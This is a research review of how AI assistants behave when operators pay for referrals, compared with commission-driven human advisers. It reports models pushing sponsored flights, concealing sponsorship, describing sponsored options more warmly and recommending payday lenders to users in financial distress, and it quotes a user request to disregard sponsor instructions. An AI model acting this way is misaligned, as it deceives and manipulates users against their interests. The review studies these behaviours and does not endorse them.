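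Most models shifted in the requested direction, but many still recommended the sponsored flight to some users when told to serve only the customer. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini instead recommended it more often in all but one case, whichever instruction they received, and their rates often rose above 90% even under the customer-only instruction. Wu and colleagues do not explain why. Claude 4.5 Opus without extended thinking recommended it much less often under all three instructions. An operator therefore can't assume that a sentence about putting customers first cancels a sentence about sponsors. It would have to test the two together on its model, or delete the sentence about sponsors.

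### Interruptions and hidden sponsorship

In the second experiment, the user had already chosen an unsponsored flight and asked the assistant to book it. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative instead of simply making the booking. The equivalent in a medical referral would be pitching a sponsored practice to a user who has already picked a dermatologist and wants a Thursday appointment.

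The models stated no false facts about either flight, but they differed in how favourably they described the sponsored one, which cost about twice as much as the requested one. In answers that mentioned the sponsored flight, Grok-4.1 Fast presented it more favourably than the requested flight at least 93% of the time, compared with at most 4% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Recent models rarely omitted the price, whereas GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku usually omitted it.

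On average, the models failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65% of the answers that mentioned the sponsored flight, although nobody had told them to hide it. Of the five models in the table, Claude 4.5 Opus was the least likely both to recommend the expensive flight and to disclose the sponsorship. It mentioned a sponsored flight in about three-quarters of its answers but seldom told the user that the airline was a sponsor.

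The disclosure figures are less reliable than they look, because Wu and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4o, to judge the answers. In a later replication, GPT-4o found hidden sponsorship in 33% of 1,000 replies, while gpt-oss-120b found it in 5% of the same replies. The measured share of recommendations for sponsored flights also varied with the judge, from 47% to as much as 71%.

### Unneeded services and predatory loans

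The last set of experiments comes closer to testing whether the model refers the user at all. The user asked for help with a maths problem that the model could solve. The system prompt named three study services, Chegg, Brainly and Photomath, and included an instruction to promote them when the model believed this was necessary for the user's benefit.

Every model tried to solve the problem in every trial, so none withheld help to create business for the sponsor. Many models can solve such problems almost perfectly, so under the prompt's condition they had little reason to mention a study service. Yet Grok-4.1 Fast mentioned one in 47% of responses and Claude 4.5 Opus in 25%, while GPT-5.1, GPT-5 Mini and Llama-4 Maverick never did. Reasoning made some models more likely to mention one, raising the rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash from 13% to 74%. These mentions are a mild form of over-referral,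 because the user already had the model's answer and could ignore the suggestion.

The results were worse when Wu and colleagues kept the same prompt but replaced the study services with Advance America and SpeedyCash, which offer payday loans, small short-term loans at very high cost. The user was in financial trouble, short of rent money in one version and unable to pay for a younger brother's insulin in another. Claude 4.5 Opus suggested the lenders in at most 1% of responses. Every other model tested did so in at least 60%, and GPT-5 Mini and Qwen-3 Next reached 100% when run with little or no reasoning.

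Models that behaved well in one test did not necessarily behave well in the other. GPT-5.1 never promoted a study service but promoted a payday lender in 71% of responses, while Claude 4.5 Opus did the opposite. An operator that tests its assistant only on harmless referrals could miss dangerous ones.

### A request that removes the bias

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments in May 2026 on twelve models: ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, both from the original set. The open-weight models chose the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time, and the OpenAI models chose it 53.0% of the time. Individual rates ranged from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. All ten open-weight models favoured sponsors more for wealthier users.

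On GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the commission from 1% to 20% moved the rate by no more than 5 percentage points, in no consistent direction. Raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 moved it by 78 to 80 points. Most of that jump occurred between $500 and $5,000, so the rate depended mainly on whether the user could afford the ticket at all.

Maier and colleagues present their fitted α of 0.81 as a close match for the original 0.86, but the two numbers seem to be on different scales. An α of 0.81 in their equation corresponds to a probability of about 69%, 17 points below the original, so the general pattern replicates better than the exact figure.

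Their main addition was to let the user resist. They kept the sponsorship instruction and added one of four short requests to the user's message.

| What the user asks | Sponsored flight recommended, open-weight models | Sponsored flight recommended, OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |
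| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |

The table matters less than the paper's title implies. The most effective request also included an instruction to choose the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction alone worked almost as well. A clear criterion that the user could state and the model could apply reduced the bias. Asking the model to be independent, without such a criterion, left much of the bias in place. A system prompt telling GPT-4o to serve only the customer reduced its rate from 45% to 26%, while the request for a table reduced it to zero.

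The two OpenAI models still promoted payday loans in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. Maier and colleagues counted a reply as a promotion if it contained certain words, such as "payday loan", even if it warned against the loans. They checked 30 replies and put the overcount below 2%, but 30 replies are too few to support so precise a figure. They tested the four user requests only on flights, so we don't know whether a request would also have stopped the loan promotions. A user who needs money for insulin that day is also unlikely to think of making such a request.

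### Whom the agent works for

The models in these experiments worked for a booking website, and they might treat sponsors differently if they worked for the traveller. Wadi and Ma test this in *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?* (2026) by varying whom a shopping agent acts for. According to the summary in *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026), a "Sponsored" label normally makes an agent less likely to choose an item, but Wadi and Ma found that this effect is weaker when the agent's system prompt tells it to act for a booking platform.

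That finding matters for referrals because the same model can act for the user in one product and for a marketplace in another. A label on dermatologist B might make the user's own assistant less likely to recommend B but have no effect on a clinic network's assistant. The role alone has an effect, so this difference can appear even if the operator doesn't mention commissions.

Sponsored placement can sway even an agent that shops for a user. *CAVEAT* (September 2026) tested agents in online shops designed to favour certain products, which appeared in labelled sponsored slots near the top of the search results. GPT-5.6-Sol-low, a much newer model than those Wu and colleagues tested, bought the best product 100% of the time without sponsored placement and 63.3% of the time with it. When a worse product moved into a sponsored slot, purchases of it rose from 0 of 60 to 48 of 60.

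This appears to conflict with the finding that labels make agents less likely to choose an option. But a sponsored slot combines a label with a prominent position, and the position probably had the stronger effect here. The problem persists in newer models.

### Advertisements in tool results

Wu and colleagues put the sponsor in the system prompt, while Pouryousef and colleagues looked for sponsors in the results that outside tools return to an agent. In November 2026 they contacted 101,363 open MCP servers and called the servers' read-only tools.

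Evidence of advertising appeared on 579 of the servers, or 0.57%, and 226 of these returned advertisements in response to the test queries. Among software packages that users install on their own computers, the share was 0.04%. On about half of the 226, the company running the server had inserted the advertisements itself, mostly as affiliate links that earn it a commission. A rule that applied only to advertising networks would therefore miss many of these advertisements.

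Repeating a query returned nearly the same advertisements, but changing the topic or showing an intention to buy replaced many of them. Disclosure did not vary with the query in the same way. Only 9.3% of the 6,499 advertisements had an explicit sponsored label, and 42.2% had none of the five kinds of disclosure that Pouryousef and colleagues looked for, such as the advertiser's name, which left a model with no disclosure to pass on. About 65% of the links also hid their destinations.

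Pouryousef and colleagues propose that servers attach a standard mark to each paid item, which the assistant's software could show to the user regardless of what the model writes. This would prevent the model from dropping the label, but it wouldn't help dermatologist A, who isn't in the results.

The low share of servers with advertising is only partly reassuring. Another 159,724 servers required credentials, so Pouryousef and colleagues could not see what they return. A booking platform that requires agents to register, as Zocdoc does, could easily be among them. The count also gives every server equal weight, though one large marketplace may handle more referrals than thousands of small servers.

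### From flights to professionals

None of these experiments used real referrals that a professional had paid for. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, a review of how chatbots select medical information, found only two studies on commercial structure or repeated brand choices in consumer health, and neither demonstrated systematic commercial steering. The review cites results from other fields as evidence that the mechanism exists, such as programming assistants that replaced a service the user had specified, but cautions against expecting effects of the same size in health.

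The closest evidence on choosing a doctor involves no payment to the assistant. In *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, Gillani and Baig (2026) showed seven models sets of five invented family doctors and asked for one recommendation from each set. The researchers randomly varied each doctor's name, patient rating, price per visit, experience and position in the list, among other details, and collected 40,068 usable responses. Raising a doctor's rating from 3.9 to 4.7 increased the chance of a recommendation by 31.4 percentage points. Raising the price of a visit from $90 to $190 reduced it by 20.0 points.

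Position in the list mattered much less. Being listed first helped a doctor as much as cutting the price of a visit by $11. Paid placement that only changed the order of five fully described doctors would therefore have little effect on these models, most of which are small and none recent. Doctors with female names had a 2.5-point advantage over those with male names. The models almost never mentioned gender or ethnicity when they explained their choices, so asking an assistant why it chose a doctor may not reveal what influenced it.

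The heavy reliance on ratings points to the main difference between doctors and flights, which is that a doctor's quality is harder to judge. A model comparing two flights has nearly all the information that matters to the user, including the price. For two dermatologists, it has star ratings, fees and years in practice, which are only rough guides to whether either will diagnose a rash correctly. Even after the visit, the user may not know whether the diagnosis was right, because a rash that clears up might have done so anyway.

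This means a smaller λ can steer the user. B needed a λ above 0.001 to overtake A because the assistant could see the full difference of 0.06 between them. If ratings and other visible details show a difference of only 0.01, a λ of 0.00017, about a sixth as large, is enough. The user still loses 0.06. A developer could add such a small weight as a tie-breaker, believing it harmless because it applies only when two doctors seem equally good.

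It also weakens the two protections that worked for flights. Many models were less likely to recommend the sponsored ticket when the user couldn't afford it, but a patient with insurance may pay the same amount for either dermatologist, so the price gives the model no reason to avoid the sponsored one. The user also can't ask for the cheapest acceptable dermatologist as confidently as the cheapest acceptable flight, because she doesn't know which dermatologists are acceptable. A neutral table of ratings, prices and waiting times would still help her compare dermatologists without being swayed by paid placement, but it would include only those the server had returned.

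## How users respond to paid recommendations and disclosure

The user with the rash now sees three dermatologists listed. If she could tell which of them had paid and discount that recommendation by the right amount, a biased ranking would do her little harm. Disclosure is meant to let her do this. Experiments with people suggest that users seldom notice paid influence in a chat, and that telling them about it helps in some settings but hardly helps in others.

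### Choosing a free book

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 Americans who read e-books to choose one of 5,495 Kindle titles, which they expected to receive afterwards. Some used an ordinary search engine, and the others chatted with one of five models (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235b or DeepSeek v3.2). The researchers marked a random fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, so people would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time if nothing influenced their choice. They preregistered both experiments, recording their predictions and planned analysis in advance.

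| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books at the top, no label | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored book first, neutral descriptions, no label | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade, no label | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, model told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

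Moving from search to a chat with neutral descriptions raised the rate from 22.4% by 4.4 percentage points, which could be chance. Telling the model to persuade added another 34.4 points, bringing the rate to 61.2%. The usual summary of this result compares only the first and last figures, which combines the effects of the interface and the persuasion. The five models did not differ significantly from one another.

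Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant identified as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. Only 22.3% of people noticed any bias when the model persuaded openly, and 14.6% when it hid its purpose. Those who noticed usually identified the right books. Even with labels on the screen, accuracy was only 35.1%, though some participants may not have considered a labelled promotion to be bias.

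The models seldom lied, but they wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, praised it more warmly and connected it to the reader's stated tastes. They also attached caveats to the other books or described them in a flat sentence. These two tactics were more strongly associated with choosing a sponsored book than any others, including personalisation. The association could partly reflect the kind of conversation, because the models chose which tactics to use.

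Dermatologist A could lose a patient to dermatologist B, who paid for placement, in the same way. The assistant might write two sentences on how often B treats itchy rashes like the patient's, and describe A as "a general dermatology practice; some reviewers mention waiting times". Both descriptions could be true. From a label on B, the user would learn that B had paid, but not that the assistant had undersold A.

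This may be why the labels had so little effect. The warning and labels together lowered the rate by 5.7 points. This difference was not statistically significant, but the standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of about 12.5 points to an increase of about 1 point. They could have removed anywhere from none to up to 30% of the model's influence above the 20% baseline. Salvi and colleagues also ran the labelled condition two weeks after the unlabelled one, with newly recruited participants, so this comparison is weaker than one within a single experiment.

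After choosing, each participant could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept it, with no significant difference between conditions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models had created real conviction, but this seems too strong, because about two-thirds of participants gave up a book that cost $7.40 on average for a dollar, so most can't have cared much which book they had. When the researchers then revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion conditions, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the labels all along.

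The low stakes are the main reason not to apply the 61.2% to doctors or lawyers. A reader who dislikes a free book can stop after ten pages, but someone choosing a lawyer to fight a foreclosure may read reviews or ask a friend first. On the other hand, patients need the assistant's opinion more than readers do, because it is harder to judge a dermatologist than to judge a book from its description. The experiment also covered a single session and chose sponsors at random, whereas a real company could promote the practice most likely to appeal to each user.

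### What users notice about chatbot advertising

In an earlier experiment on advertisements placed within everyday answers, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024, *GenAI Advertising*) had 179 people use a chatbot for about half an hour. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o and had either no advertising, unlabelled product mentions, or the same mentions with a "Sponsored" icon that opened an explanation. Between 67% and 88% of those in the advertising groups noticed products or brands, but many took them for ordinary suggestions. One participant who saw two online course providers mentioned assumed they were simply popular and trustworthy.

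About half of the people shown the icon said they had not noticed it, and only three or four clicked it. Many more used the chat to ask why a product had come up or to tell the chatbot to stop mentioning it. With GPT-4o, participants rated answers containing unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than answers without advertisements, partly because some took the advertisers' links for references. Once participants learned about the advertising, they called it manipulative and intrusive. Each group had only about 30 people, so the ratings are less reliable than the finding that people overlook the icon.

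*The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 34 people who were shown pairs of chatbot answers, one manipulative and one neutral, and asked about the difference. Participants readily objected to an obvious commercial agenda, but they often missed flattery, politeness and long-windedness, or accepted them as normal chatbot behaviour. They missed some of the manipulation even with a neutral answer beside it for comparison, which users of a real assistant don't have.

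Given these results, the user with the rash would have trouble spotting a paid referral. She asked for a dermatologist, so being referred to one wouldn't look out of place the way a soft drink does in the middle of advice on low mood.

### Why opinions are harder to move

Covert persuasion by chatbots can also have almost no effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three chatbots for eight weeks. One covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two were unmodified, but users in one of those groups had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

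Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments which assign people to persuasive conversations probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't make its users sit through one. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues more broadly that the superhuman persuasion seen in studies has not shown up outside them.

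In one experiment, a covert campaign changed almost nobody's views on policy, while in another, a covert sales pitch doubled the share of people who chose a sponsored book. Nobody has compared the two kinds of persuasion directly, but at least three of the many differences between the experiments probably help explain the different results.

A slightly flattering description can change a user's choice when two options are close. Suppose she rates A at 0.90 and B at 0.84 on the match-quality scale used for ranking. She will book B instead if its description makes it seem 0.07 better than it is. By contrast, a voter whose support for a policy is 20 out of 100 won't switch sides unless her support rises by more than 30 points. The options in the book experiment were close by design, because the software retrieved the five best matches for each request and then made one of them the sponsored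 option.

People also defend views they already hold, but someone asking for a novel or a dermatologist usually has no favourite among the names suggested. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments on loosely held opinions, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in persuading a machine.

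Finally, the covert chatbot could try to influence users only when its subject came up, which may have happened rarely in eight weeks of recipes and emails. A user who asks for a dermatologist has already raised the subject, and every sentence of the reply can affect her choice. In this respect, a referral is like the single open conversation that moved opinion by 21 points.

Focused conversations can also change what people do with their money. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising real donations for Save the Children. Referrals to unfamiliar professionals therefore seem closer to the book experiment than to the political one. But a patient who has seen the same dermatologist for ten years would probably be as hard for an assistant to persuade as a committed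 voter.

### How disclosure can backfire

In the best-known experiment on disclosing conflicts of interest, from *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), students guessed how much money was in jars of coins after a brief look from a distance. Other students, acting as advisers, examined the jars up close and sent the guessers a suggestion. Guessers earned more for accurate guesses, and so did some advisers, but other advisers earned more when the guess was too high. In one version, the guessers learned about this conflict, and the advisers knew that they would.

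| Adviser's pay | Average suggestion | Average guess | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| For an accurate guess | $16.48 | $14.21 | $2.27 |
| For a high guess, undisclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $3.35 |
| For a high guess, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.02 |

Disclosure made guessers more sceptical. Their guesses were $2.67 further below the advice than those of guessers who didn't know about the conflict. But the advisers had raised their suggestions by $4.00, so the guesses still ended up $1.33 higher. Guessers earned less with disclosure than without it, and advisers earned more.

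Cain and colleagues offer two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. Advisers who expect their advice to be discounted may exaggerate to compensate. They may also feel freer to look after themselves once they have warned the other person, an effect called moral licensing. The guessers discounted the advice too little because they had no way to know how far off it was, and because a suggested number is hard to ignore.

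*The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that disclosure can also pressure people to follow advice. In its experiments, people chose between two lotteries after an adviser had recommended the worse one. When the adviser disclosed that he would gain from that choice, people trusted the advice less but were more likely to follow it. They knew that refusing would deny him a payment, and refusing could look like an accusation of dishonesty. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from someone else, when people could decide in private, and when they could change their minds later.

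Later research has narrowed the pessimistic conclusion. In *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts Nor Helps*, Ismayilova and Potters (2013) found what the title states. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Those who would have to disclose it turned it down more often, and their advice improved. The advisers in the coin experiment had no such choice. Disclosure may therefore do more good by deterring a company from taking the money than by helping a user interpret the advice.

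In a field test, Rose, Sah and colleagues (2021) sent letters to about 1,900 patients of the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital, before their appointments. Some letters described the payments that the patient's doctor received from industry. Patients who got these letters knew more about the payments afterwards, but the researchers detected no change in their trust or in how many kept their appointments. The patients had already chosen their doctors, whereas an assistant would disclose payments before the user chose.

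Social pressure to follow a recommendation is probably weaker when it comes from an AI assistant, because the user can ignore it in private without offending anyone and can usually cancel the appointment. Sah and colleagues saw the pressure ease under similar conditions. Discounting the recommendation too little remains a problem, because a user who learns that B paid still doesn't know how much worse B is than A.

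Moral licensing is a theory about human advisers, and the models in the book experiment used almost the same tactics with labels as without them. The only difference was that with labels they sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality, which made the disclosure part of the sales pitch. Disclosure could still make the people who set the ranking weights feel entitled to give fees more weight, though no experiment has tested this. For example, after adding a label, a product team might think it fair to raise λ, the weight on each dollar of fees, from 0.001 to 0.004.

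### When warnings help

Recent experiments on political persuasion are more encouraging. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for it on behalf of a campaign. The conversation shifted participants' views by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale, and by 13.1 points when a card and a banner identified the content as AI-generated. When the card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

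Almost everyone noticed the plain label, since 97.8% remembered it. But they already knew what it disclosed, as at least 98% of participants in every group realised they were talking to an AI. People who saw the quoted instructions learned something new, and they reported arguing back more. The card disclosed the goal, the method and the concealment together, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered.

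A general warning can work about as well as a more specific one. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced the change in political attitudes by 48.1%. Also telling participants which side the model would argue for made no significant difference. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found a smaller reduction of 28% when they told people in a short message that ChatGPT was biased against their political party.

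Other kinds of AI influence can persist even when people are warned about them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong lowered their trust in it, but left them about as convinced that they were right and no more willing to make amends. In *Just the Facts* (2026), telling people that an AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect on their belief in conspiracy theories. That effect seems to depend on evidence, since it shrank sharply when the researchers told the AI to argue without any.

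A plausible explanation for this pattern is that a warning helps when people already have an opinion of their own. A voter who learns that a chatbot is arguing for one side can return to her own opinion and think of objections. A reader choosing among five unfamiliar novels has no such opinion, and neither does a patient choosing among three unfamiliar dermatologists. A warning may make the patient doubt the recommended dermatologist, but she still has no basis for preferring another. This would explain why warnings halved the effects in politics but made only a small difference for books, though the experiments also differ in their wording, models and measures.

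A warning can also lead users to discount good advice. If it halves the influence of everything an assistant recommends, it may weaken a referral to an emergency department as well as one to a sponsored clinic. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in general trust in AI, but they left the effect on beneficial persuasion to future research.

### Four ways an assistant could disclose

The ways an assistant could disclose a paid referral differ in the information they give the user and in how well researchers have tested them.

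| Form of disclosure | What the user with the rash would see | Tested on people using a chatbot? |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "Sponsored" beside dermatologist B | Yes, for books and other products |
| Sentence on the payment | "B's practice pays us $60 if you book" | Only for political persuasion, with no payment involved |
| Best unpaid alternative | A, who pays nothing, described as fully as B | No |
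| Truthful answer when asked | "Yes, B pays us for bookings" | No, though users do ask |

The sponsorship label is the weakest of these on the evidence so far. Half of the users in one experiment overlooked it, and it had no clear effect in the other experiment. Users also see the label only if the software passes it on, and models often omit sponsorship even when they have that information.

The effect of a label depends largely on where it appears. Erickson (2025), in *Fake Friends and Sponsored Ads*, distinguishes a banner separate from the answer from an advertisement written into it. He describes a "fake friend dilemma", in which a user believes that the chatbot is acting for her while it serves another goal. In one of his invented examples, a chatbot names an antidepressant in its advice to a person with depressive symptoms, who cannot tell whether this is a medical suggestion or an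 advertisement. Erickson ran no experiment on users, but the distinction fits the results for books, where a label did little to counter persuasion in the surrounding text.

A sentence naming the payer and the amount gives the user more information for judging the recommendation. The political experiments suggest that stating a motive can halve an assistant's influence, but none of them involved a commission. People in the coin experiment were told about the payment and still discounted the advice too little. The amount could also mislead users. A $60 fee doesn't mean that B is $60 worse for the user, and a $5 fee may sound harmless even if it decided the ranking.

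When every dermatologist on the list pays the same fee, disclosing only dermatologist B's payment would mislead the user about the others. She would need to know that the company earns a fee if she books with any of them and nothing if she tries a cream first. None of these experiments tested a disclosure like this, which concerns the decision to refer her at all.

Unlike the other forms of disclosure, showing the best unpaid alternative gives users a reason to choose someone else. The assistant would have to do more than list the alternative's name, though. Readers in the book experiment saw four unsponsored books for every sponsored one, and most still chose a sponsored one when the model tried to persuade them. Switching from persuasive to neutral descriptions made a difference of 34.4 points, six times the apparent effect of the warning and labels. An operator could aim for the same result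 by having all the descriptions written by a model that doesn't know who has paid.

Maier and colleagues tested a similar idea, a request for a neutral table, but they measured what the models recommended and did not study people's choices. It is also unclear who should pick the "best" alternative. A company could satisfy the rule by showing a dermatologist who hasn't paid for placement but has a six-week wait. A company whose network admits only doctors who pay would have no unpaid alternative to show.

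Telling users about payment when they ask fits how people behave, since participants in Tang and colleagues' study typed questions about the advertisements far more often than they clicked the icon. But users must suspect something before they ask. If only the 22.3% who noticed bias in the persuasive book chat had asked about it, the rest would have learned nothing. The assistant must also have the information. If a booking server returns a sponsored dermatologist without marking the payment, the assistant should say it doesn't know whether anyone paid, because "nobody paid for this" would be false.

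An experiment could compare all four forms by having people with a described health problem choose among dermatologists of known quality, some of them sponsored. It should measure both how good their choices are and how often they pick a sponsored doctor. A warning that drives everyone away from sponsored doctors would look successful on the second measure, even if a sponsored doctor was the best choice for some people.

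## What commissions do to human advisers and brokers

The experiments on chatbots lasted minutes or weeks, and nobody's home or pension depended on them. Estate agents, financial advisers, doctors and senior-care advisers have long earned money from their recommendations, and researchers have measured some of the effects. Economic theory suggests that these effects should be mixed, because a commission can lead an adviser to recommend a better provider as well as a worse one.

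### When a commission misleads

*Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2012) models an adviser who earns commissions but also cares whether the customer gets a suitable product. Suppose two clinics, North and South, treat the same rash differently, and each suits some patients better. A patient can't tell which suits her, but the adviser can estimate q, the probability that North does. North pays the adviser fₙ for each patient referred, and South pays fₛ. Sending her to the right clinic is also worth w dollars to the adviser, perhaps because of conscience, reputation or the risk of a fine.

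Recommending North is worth fₙ + qw to the adviser, and recommending South is worth fₛ + (1 − q)w. The adviser therefore recommends North when

q ≥ 1/2 − (fₙ − fₛ)/(2w)

If the two commissions are equal, the threshold is 50% and every patient goes to the clinic that probably suits her better, however large the commissions are. If North pays $40 more and w is $200, the threshold falls to 40%. Patients whose q is between 40% and 50% then go to North although South would probably suit them better. If w is $100 instead, the same $40 difference lowers the threshold to 30%.

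Two clinics with the same costs have the same reason to pay a commission, so in the model their commissions match and the advice remains sound. This result depends on both clinics paying. A free clinic that pays no commission loses patients to any competitor that pays one.

Commissions can also do some good when the clinics' costs differ. Suppose the right clinic is worth $500 more to a patient than the wrong one, and North can treat her for $100 less than South can. A patient with a q of 45% loses $50 on average by going to North, but treating her there saves $100, so sending her to North is efficient. The break-even point is a q of 40%, the same threshold that the $40 difference in commissions produced when w was $200.

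However, the clinics won't necessarily settle on that difference. North earns more per patient and can afford to pay more, but it must pay any increase on all its referrals, including patients the adviser would have sent anyway. If every value of q is equally likely and both clinics earn enough to pay commissions, the model's equations give these thresholds:

| Value the adviser places on suitability (w) | Threshold with hidden commissions | Threshold with disclosed commissions | Efficient threshold |
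|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 33.9% | 41.1% | 40% |
| $83 | 40.0% | 43.3% | 40% |
| $200 | 44.1% | 45.5% | 40% |

When the adviser cares little about suitability, hidden commissions send too many patients to North. Disclosure corrects most of this, because patients who see North's commission rise trust the recommendation less and will pay less for the treatment, so North gains less from raising the commission. When the adviser cares a lot about suitability, North gets too few patients with or without disclosure, and disclosure makes the shortfall slightly worse. Kellogg Insight's *Commissions, Kickbacks, and Consumers* concludes that disclosure is good policy where a broker's future reputation doesn't matter, but may backfire in the more common case where it does.

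A low cap on commissions moves the threshold towards 50%, which is best for suitability but doesn't account for North's lower costs. Inderst and Ottaviani also find that disclosure gives advisers less reason to invest in training, because advisers receive the value of better advice through hidden commissions.

The case for commissions is weaker if the aim is to serve the patient. In the model, clinics charge as much as patients expect the treatment to be worth, so patients gain nothing from North's lower costs. If North lowered its price by the $100, an assistant acting only for the patient would reach the same 40% threshold by comparing prices, without a commission. The model also assumes that patients correctly judge how commissions affect advice, but most people in the book experiment noticed no bias.

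### Homes and investments

American home sellers have traditionally offered a commission to the buyer's agent, who therefore earns less if the buyer chooses a home with a low commission. Barwick, Pathak and Wong (2017), in *Conflicts of Interest and Steering in Residential Brokerage*, studied 653,475 listings in eastern Massachusetts from 1998 to 2011. Homes offering lower commissions were 5% less likely to sell (for example, 57 in 100 rather than 60) and took 12% longer to sell.

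Sellers choose what commission to offer, so the comparison isn't a randomised experiment. A seller who offers less might also insist on a higher price, or might have hired an agent who makes less effort. Barwick and colleagues examined both explanations and concluded that buyers' agents were avoiding homes with lower commissions. They also found that most sellers offered nearly the same rate. Steering helps explain this, because a seller who offers less than the others risks a slower sale. Similar pressure could make a dermatologist pay a booking fee she would rather refuse, once her competitors pay it.

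A newer study of 265,000 listings in 30 American markets from June 2021 to February 2022, summarised in ConsumerAffairs' *Study finds real estate agents steer buyers away from low-commission homes*, also found that homes with lower commissions sold more slowly and drew fewer views online. The difference in views is harder to interpret. Agents may have sent their clients fewer links to these homes, but buyers also browse by themselves and may have found the homes less attractive.

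Property websites now face accusations of steering too. Larsen (2026) reports in *Court Report* that Zillow, a large American property site, was contesting a lawsuit over steering in September 2026. The allegation is unproven, so it does not yet add to the evidence from sales.

For *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar observed advice directly by sending trained testers with different investment portfolios to financial advisers. Some portfolios reflected a mistake that an adviser can profit from, such as chasing funds with high recent returns. Others, such as a well-diversified portfolio of index funds with very low fees, gave the adviser little to gain.

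The advisers failed to correct their clients' mistakes and often reinforced those that were in the advisers' interest. They encouraged clients to chase returns and recommended actively managed funds with higher fees, even to clients who already held a diversified, low-fee portfolio. For those clients, the best advice was probably to change very little, which leaves an adviser with little to sell. The case of the user whose rash needs only a cream is similar.

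The audit shows a pattern that fits the advisers' interests, but it can't show what they were thinking. An adviser who sincerely believed in active management would have given the same advice, and the client would still have paid the higher fees. Each extra percentage point costs $1,000 a year on $100,000.

*Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* (Egan, Ge and Tang, 2022) uses sales records to compare the interests of brokers and their clients more directly. It examines variable annuities, which are insurance contracts for retirement whose value depends on investments. Insurers typically pay brokers higher commissions on more expensive annuities. Sales were four times as sensitive to brokers' interests as to investors'. In the terms of the clinic model, these brokers behaved as if w were small.

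### Doctors who gain from their own referrals

Doctors have long faced the same temptation. A 1948 American Medical Association editorial, which Inderst and Ottaviani quote, repeated the charge that some physicians chose the surgeon who would give them the largest share of the fee. It also described eye doctors who sent patients to opticians in return for a cut of the price of their glasses.

Mark Pauly modelled such fee-splitting in 1979. In his model, patients follow referrals up to a limit they find acceptable. If the limit is high, general doctors refer too many patients to specialists to collect the payments, but the payments can also direct patients to specialists with lower costs. The main version of the clinic model leaves out over-referral because its adviser always prefers a sale to no sale.

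Doctors who own equipment keep the revenue from the tests they order, so they can profit from a referral without a payment from anyone else. The US Government Accountability Office (2012), in *Higher Use of Advanced Imaging Services by Providers Who Self-Refer Costing Medicare Millions*, compared doctors' orders before and after they bought or leased a scanner or joined a practice that had one. Doctors who began to refer patients to their own scanners in 2009 ordered an average of 25.1 MRI scans in 2008 and 42.0 in 2010, an increase of about 67%. Orders by other doctors fell slightly over the same period.

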